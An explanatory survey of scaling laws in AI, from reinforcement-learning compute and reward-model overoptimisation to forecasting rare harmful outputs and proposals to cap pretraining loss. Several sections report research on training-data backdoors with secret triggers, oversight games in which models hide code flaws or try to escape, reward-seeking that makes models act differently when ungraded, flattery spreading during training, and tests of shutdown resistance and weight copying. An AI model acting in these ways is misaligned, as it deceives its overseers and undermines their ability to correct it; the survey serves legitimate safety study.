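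### When progress comes from reinforcement learning

Formulas for pretraining loss do not account for the compute that developers use after pretraining. Some of it goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

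Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this stage in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. At high compute, the curve approaches A roughly as a power law.

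The main test was a single run of a model with 8 billion parameters. An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65 by 100,000 hours. A power law fitted to almost the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, which implies that the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out more of the early training changed the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the S-curve's at 0.645. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, an S-curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also extrapolated well to 45,000.

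These forecasts were easier than they sound. The fitted constants for the main run (C_mid of about 10,900 hours and B = 1.70) imply that the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore changed the pass rate by at most about three percentage points. The result is good evidence for a plateau, but a forecast from the first 10,000 hours, before the model had made half of its possible gain, would have been a much harder test.

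Each ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of one early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers raised another recipe's ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also moved the halfway point from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two answer lengths in short runs would have chosen the one with the lower ceiling.

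Some recipes stopped working altogether. One based on DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The share of answers that hit the length limit was a useful guide to instability, unlike the pass-rate curve. Training typically became unstable when that share reached 10% to 15%, whereas in stable runs of the 8-billion-parameter model it stayed below 5% for most of training. Khatri and colleagues learned this from experience and had no theory from which to derive it.

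Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether early training can reveal a later plateau. They fitted both the S-curve and a formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas extrapolated reliably on mathematics tests but less so on coding and planning.

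Their theory explains why the early fits looked alike. They model training as a shift of probability towards reasoning strategies that work, and prove that both formulas approximate this process over a limited range. The maximum error grows with the square of the range. So according to the theory, a good early fit can't show whether a ceiling is near. The theory doesn't predict where the ceiling is.

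Whether a scaling law extrapolates also depends on how performance is scored. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The usual score, average reward per game, did not extrapolate well, because a game's designer decides how many points each achievement earns. They instead compared agents on the same game levels, counted the higher scorer as the winner, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and forecasts held for up to 100 times more compute than in the fitted runs. In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added 224 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent would win about 78% of contests.

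At the low end of the Craftax experiments, the best model size did not always rise with compute, so Zheng and colleagues left the smallest budget out of some fits. They connect this to ray interference. An agent generates its own training data, so progress on one skill can produce more data for that skill and slow the learning of others. They argue that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments, because the strength of this effect depends on the game.

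### Spending more compute on each answer

A developer can also improve results without further training by letting a model try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet researchers found a power law when they averaged over many problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by the mix of easy and hard problems. The table compares the failure rate on one problem with the average over problems whose success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

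| Attempts | One problem with a 10% success rate | Average over the mixed problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest problems. As the model solves those, the average failure rate falls in proportion to about 1/k. More generally, if the density of problems with a small success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1), the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the hardest problems are distributed in this way. They tested seven Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each, and confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially while the average followed a power law.

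When a model gets many attempts at each problem, developers can use theory to predict when the power law will fail. The failure rate falls faster than any power law if the test has no very hard problems, and levels off if the model can never solve some problems. A developer can therefore estimate the exponent from the distribution of single-attempt success rates. On artificial data, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages, or needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy. It cannot distinguish an impossible problem from one the model solves too rarely to expect even one success in the sample. These curves count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so a user gets the full benefit only with a reliable way to recognise the correct answer.

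Reinforcement learning also changes the curve for repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that it usually raised the success rate on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, both figures rose for one model, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. A curve measured before reinforcement learning may therefore not hold afterwards.

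## Has alignment research found scaling laws of its own?

Most requests to a language model, such as those for a summary or advice, have no answer key. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and use its scores to choose among responses or to train the language model further. The reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising its score too hard makes the responses worse. Researchers have fitted formulas to this failure, called overoptimisation, and to several other quantities that matter for safety. These formulas mostly cover smaller ranges than the scaling laws for loss, and few have correctly predicted results in advance.

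### Optimising against an imperfect judge

Measuring overoptimisation with people would be expensive, because finding out how good the responses really are takes a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one it scored higher in each. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

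They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

As a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its original and optimised distributions of responses. For best-of-n, this depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the divergence and R for the gain in gold score, they found

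best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines how strongly overoptimisation then lowers the score. The table shows a hypothetical best-of-n case with α = 1 and β = 0.25. Gold scores are in standard deviations.

| Responses per prompt, n | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
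| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score is a parabola in d, with zeros at d = 0 and d = α/β. It peaks halfway between, at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). Here the peak score is 1, reached at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 responses per prompt. A developer who generated 60,000 responses per prompt, about 400 times as many, would get a gain a third smaller.

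For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, and its height there is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. If β were 0.4 instead, the peak would move to 20 nats and the gain would be 1.79. A 20% error in β would therefore misplace the best stopping point by nearly a factor of three.

### How far the formulas extrapolate

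Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the gold scores well in an experiment with up to 60,000 responses per prompt. This was a forecast, but over a shorter range than the increase in n suggests, because sixty times as many responses raise the divergence only from about 6 nats to 10, and d, its square root, by about 30%. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker, because the researchers had already seen the high-divergence results when they chose it. They also note that it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Versions without this problem either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

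The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, both varied roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy, while β fell as the proxies grew. These trends can be used to forecast the peak gold score for a proxy size that nobody has trained. The researchers excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not fit the trend.

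The effect of the amount of preference data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Above that threshold, more data helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much.

They also optimised a language model with 6 billion parameters against the same proxies. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large, even though a larger model might be expected to exploit a proxy's flaws sooner. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

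KL divergence is also not comparable across optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so a developer cannot fit the constants on one method and apply them to the other. In practice, the developer sees only the proxy score, for which Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula. To fit α and β for a real product, a developer would have to collect many human judgements, the expense the gold model was meant to avoid.

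### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy explain part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the gold score, on average, by only half as much as the proxy score, because the other half of the increase is noise. But the gold score still rises, so noise of this kind cannot explain the fall.

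Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length even where extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which fits this explanation if larger proxies are more robust on unfamiliar responses.

Collecting new labels during training should also help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and trains a new proxy for each, the reinforcement-learning formula gives

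R = d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

With β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, a second round of labels would add 0.94 to the gain. This calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test it. It cannot hold for arbitrarily large k, because the score could then rise without limit.

The paper warns that its scaling laws may break down if more capable models can deliberately manipulate their reward models. None of the models in these experiments could do so.

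### The gold model is a proxy too

One riddle in the paper asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 responses, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

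Scores on single questions are noisy, and the formulas describe averages over many questions. The example still illustrates what Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They measured how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but a gold model can itself depart from what people want. A labeller may choose a response that only appears better, and a model trained on such labels would learn the same mistake. The formulas don't describe how large that error is or how it grows with optimisation.

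### A law for preference data

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the missing relation between preference data and the gain in gold score. They treat post-training as choosing from a list of responses whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When m is large, the best of m draws is on average about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean.

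Two budgets limit m. Choosing the best of m responses takes a KL divergence of about ln m nats, so a divergence budget of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). This explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise at first with the square root of the divergence. The second budget is M, the number of comparisons. Ranking m responses by comparing every pair takes about m²/2 comparisons, so M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) responses. The gain from data alone then grows only as √(ln M). Together,

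gain ∝ √(min(ln M, K))

Aouad and colleagues prove that, within their model, no method can beat a limit of this form, however it uses the comparisons. They give a method that comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when both budgets are large. Random errors in the labels change the limit's constants but not its form.

The formula implies that the divergence budget, K, should grow in proportion to ln M. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million doubles ln M. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, K should then double, but the attainable gain rises by only 41%.

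To test the law, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than formulas with linear or square-root growth in M. It held for both best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the model's responses according to their proxy scores.

That is a close fit rather than a forecast, and the line in Porian and colleagues' first setup also fitted almost perfectly before it extrapolated badly. The derivation supports the formula by explaining the square root and the logarithm. But the formula describes the best gain that a given amount of data can support, which levels off and never falls. It confirms the rising part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found, but the speed of the decline still has to be measured. The 70-billion-parameter gold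 model also still stands in for people.

### Forecasting the worst response

Overoptimisation formulas concern average quality, but a single response with working instructions for a weapon could do great harm. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to estimate how bad the worst query in a much larger set would be.

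A query that fails to produce a harmful response once may produce one on a later attempt, and the method relies on this. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that it produces a harmful response on any one attempt. Most queries in a test have a tiny p, but even these small values contain information about the few queries with a large p.

Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many random draws, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for −ln(−ln p). If they are right, −ln p for the most dangerous query in n falls as a power law in n. They fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

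In the hypothetical example below, the developer has tested 1,000 queries. The logarithm of the probability shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ p for the most dangerous query in n | Elicitation probability, p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
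| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The shape of this curve comes from theory, so the developer needs measurements only to estimate its two constants. The loss laws had no such theoretical support when researchers first used them. Still, the Gumbel shape is an assumption, and it may not suit every behaviour.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 or more, on two Claude models and their base versions. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a log-normal curve to all the values of −ln p instead of only the most extreme ones.

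| Forecast quantity | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that share and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those errors concern very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The extreme-value method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

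The third quantity can be high even if each query carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%, and it approaches 100% as someone keeps asking.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any text. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked each one for a keyword that made it useful. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

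They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying a model's own weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and asked whether any of up to 90,000 prompts would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no tested prompt had pushed the probability of that answer above 50%. A model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

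The largest extrapolation was to about a thousand times the size of the test, still far short of billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source. An attacker who studies the model and adapts would violate that assumption, as would users who find new applications for it. The forecast applies to one finished model, so a developer who trains a larger one has to measure its elicitation probabilities again. Like forecasts of task scores, it also covers only behaviours that somebody has already thought of.

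Measuring very small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by steering a model towards the harmful behaviour and sampling from the steered version. To correct for the steering, it weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the steered one. This technique, importance sampling, could provide better inputs for Jones and colleagues' forecasts, but would not show whether the extrapolation is right.

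### A curve for oversight

Some developers hope that weaker, trusted AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve relating the skill of an overseer, and of the system it oversees, to general ability. They had language models play games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role and plotted it against the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

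Their curve has three straight pieces:

E(g) = E₁ for g below g₁

E(g) = E₁ + s·(g − g₁) for g between g₁ and g₂

E(g) = E₂ for g above g₂

Here g is general ability and E is skill in the game. A model with too little general ability cannot play at all, and above some level, more ability does not increase skill. Between those points, skill rises with slope s. All three ranges appeared in a simple counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 and try to reach 21. Once a model has found the winning strategy, it cannot improve.

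The four oversight games differed greatly in how quickly players' ratings rose with general ability. In one, a model hid a flaw in a computer program and another model inspected the program. Ratings rose steeply for the models hiding flaws and hardly at all for the inspectors. In debates before a judge, the judges' ratings rose while the debaters' stayed flat. In Mafia, a game of secret roles, both sides' ratings rose, but the side trying to detect deception gained more.

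The slopes matter because even a small difference between them adds up as general ability increases. Suppose an inspector with a slope of 0.2 and an attacker with a slope of 1.0 start with equal ratings. If both gain 200 points of general ability, the attacker pulls ahead by 160 points in the game, and the inspector's chance of winning falls from 50% to 28%.

But a slope can obscure why results change. More capable attackers won the coding game more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended, not because the flaws were harder to detect. Results also varied by question set, with judges improving on three sets of debate questions but showing mostly flat performance on a fourth. The upper plateau is as hard to predict as other bends in scaling curves, and Engels and colleagues fitted a simpler line where the data showed no plateau.

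### Poisoned documents and incoherent errors

Measuring a trend sometimes shows that researchers had assumed the wrong one. An attacker can poison a model by planting documents in its training text that make it misbehave when it later sees a secret trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, which would mean that attacking a larger model takes more documents, because developers train larger models on more text.

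In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack stayed almost the same, so the share of poisoned text needed fell by a factor of about 43 between the smallest training set and the largest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training.

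This is a power law with an exponent close to zero. Attacks on large models are easier than the percentage assumption implied, because the attacker's task stays the same while the amount of text that defenders must screen grows. The experiments span a factor of about 22 in model size. Assuming that the number stays constant for models trained on tens of trillions of tokens is an extrapolation, but a flat trend over this range is enough to reject proportional growth.

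Results on how models fail are harder to turn into a law. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They split a model's error on a task into bias, the part that repeats across runs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

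Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so its squared error, also 16, is all variance and its incoherence is 100%. A model that alternates between 12 and 16 has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 20%.

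Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted, on every task and frontier model they measured. The direction of the effect of model size depended on the experiment, so a developer cannot use size alone to forecast which kind of failure to expect. They nevertheless infer that scale is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

Incoherence is also easy to misread because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a larger model has half the bias of a smaller one but the same variance, its incoherence is higher even though its total error is lower. Erratic failures may be less worrying than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they can still do serious damage in a long task where one bad action is hard to undo.

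Some trends may make models harder to supervise as they improve. OpenAI researchers found in November 2026 that as pretraining improves, models get better at reasoning without writing down the steps.

### Which traits spread in training

All of these measurements start from behaviour people have already seen. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research explained that it was prioritising the study of trends because tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. One approach is to use mathematics from evolutionary biology to calculate which behaviours reinforcement learning will make more common.

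The Price equation describes how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. If individuals with more of the trait have more offspring, the average rises in proportion to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, the individuals are a model's attempts at a problem, and reward takes the place of offspring. *Trait hitchhiking* is the spread of a trait that merely tends to accompany high reward.

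*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy, a table of probabilities over a limited set of actions. Reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers varied how strongly a second trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the change closely. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however well it would have been rewarded. The equation takes the covariance as an input, so it can explain the change at each step more easily than it can forecast a whole run, which also requires knowing how the covariance will change during training.

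*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes a step further and predicts changes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the group's average, so the advantages average zero. According to the report, a behaviour present in a share π of attempts, with an average advantage Ā, gains log-weight

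Δθ = κη·π·Ā

in each batch, where κη is a constant of the training recipe.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its attempts, and these have an average advantage of 0.4. The other 80% must then average −0.1. Flattery gains 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 units of κη, and its absence loses 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the log-odds of flattery rise by 0.16 units. In general, if g is the difference between the two average advantages, here 0.5, the log-odds rise by

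2κη·g·π(1 − π)

If the model flattered in only 1% of attempts, with the same g, the log-odds would rise about 16 times more slowly. A rare behaviour can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, even though the pressure in its favour never changes. A developer who judged the behaviour only by its frequency early in training would underestimate how common it could become.

The Beam developers fitted κη to a single run and used it to predict how much the reward would rise on parts of the training signal aimed at different principles of behaviour. They report that the equation also correctly predicted how far changes to the reward function would suppress misbehaviour. This method is closer to a scaling law than the Price equation is, because its inputs are available before the run. But it can only make a prediction if some attempts already show the behaviour, and κη is specific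 to one training recipe.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common and quantifies each one, so that researchers can compare and test these quantities instead of relying on qualitative arguments about which traits training favours. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the decomposition in experiments with several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

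*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay from the same line of work, shows the kind of prediction such a theory might make. It concerns reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how to get a high reward and acting on the conclusion, whatever the task. In a toy model, each attempt either uses this habit or relies on skills specific to the task. Task-specific skills improve mainly through practice on similar tasks. If reward-seeking carries over between tasks at least as well as those skills do, and starts with some advantage on average, then training on more varied tasks means that more kinds of task reinforce it.

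In simulations, reward-seeking could therefore become dominant even if it was very rare at first, provided the training was varied enough. When the variety required was plotted against the initial probability of reward-seeking on logarithmic axes, the result was a nearly straight line. This is a scaling law for a model that exists only as equations. The essay warns against taking the model's details seriously, since the model assumes, for example, that getting better at a task in one way does not help with doing it the other way. It proposes testing the assumptions on small language models in which researchers can measure or set the relevant quantities.

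A reward-seeking model won't necessarily behave badly, but it may act differently when it believes nobody is grading it. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run, taught each that its grader and another authority wanted different things, and observed which it tried to please. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

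Both results could be right. According to these theories, a habit spreads only if it is present at the start and brings more reward than the alternatives, and o3 may meet a condition that Olmo 3 does not. To test that explanation, researchers would have to measure both conditions in a model before training it, predict whether reward-seeking will spread, and then run the training.

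## Can a loss curve serve as a safety limit?

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set limits on new models based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until researchers could better understand and monitor the models beyond it. For this to work, loss has to fall predictably enough that a company can tell when it is approaching a limit, and it has to track whatever makes models dangerous. Within two weeks outside researchers had examined both assumptions, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had published its own loss curve in reply.

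### The proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly make use of it. The essay gives the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

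GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased one. If these losses are in nats per token, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for Astra.

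Pachocki observes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. He admits that nobody knows what these will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also predicts that safety audits will become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. He therefore proposes "common limits", which companies would not cross before reaching a concrete milestone. One such milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

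Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, responded that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the graph (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). His remark fits the poor record of forecasting new abilities from loss. A company can stop at 0.70 without knowing which abilities lie below it, but it can't tell from the curve whether 0.70 is too late or needlessly early.

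*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems with a loss limit. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to specific safety tests, they leave out progress after pretraining, and their floor is unknown. Without knowing the floor, it is hard to judge how large a step the next drop in loss is. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the reducible loss, which would take about 21 times the compute at the exponent of 0.154 from the published Chinchilla constants. If the floor is 0.30, the same drop removes 13% and would take about 2.5 times the compute.

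### A faster fall since February 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times.

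How soon OpenAI would reach a limit depends heavily on which rate holds. At the recent rate, it would go from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, it would take nearly a year and a half to reach 0.70 and more than two years to reach 0.68.

One explanation for the break is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI agents now do much of it. Another is that OpenAI's pretraining improvements accumulated for years and then reached its products together. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, so OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from post-training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that reached a loss of 0.876 in early 2025. OpenAI could therefore build a better base model well before 2026, but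 did not use one that good for its next flagship models.

The break could also be partly an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data set is small. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected the earlier part of the curve. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token would have risen from 0.91 to 0.96 even if the predictions were equally good. This would hide some real progress and make the line before 2026 look too flat.

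Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which makes a pure artefact less likely, though the acceleration is weaker than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or 0.020 a year. By November it had fallen to 0.225 for an unreleased model, or 0.043 a year. But between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5.5 in September the rate was only 0.017 a year, so the evidence for a speed-up comes from the last few models. METR suggests that Anthropic differs from OpenAI partly because its loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

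### Dates and compute

None of these rates is a scaling law, because METR's lines relate loss to time, not training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's data but would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI has not published. If a company stopped training new models, its loss would stop falling, even though the scaling law would still hold.

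The two kinds of curve are related through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Suppose the reducible loss, R, follows a power law in effective compute with exponent b. Over a short period, the yearly fall in loss is then about

b · R · ln g

where g is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast with the same b and R, ln g must be 7.1 times as large. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been tripling every year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year, which is hardly believable. If it had been growing by only 30% a year, growth of a little over sixfold would be enough.

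Unless the exponent changed, the calculation suggests that OpenAI's released base models had barely been improving. That is consistent with a backlog of delayed improvements, but research may also have sped up. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because only a lasting increase in research speed would sustain the faster progress after the backlog ran out. Pachocki thinks many pretraining advances could again arrive together as soon as 2027.

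The growing role of efficiency is also the best argument for limiting loss instead of compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less, often much less, including models that advanced the frontier. A compute limit at that threshold would miss these models, but a limit on loss would count any gain in pretraining, whether from more chips or better methods.

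### Capability indices without the break

If lower loss makes models more capable, then when loss suddenly starts falling faster, their test results should also improve faster. METR checked two indices that each combine many benchmarks into one score: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and METR's own index, MCI, whose latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Neither shows a break in early 2026.

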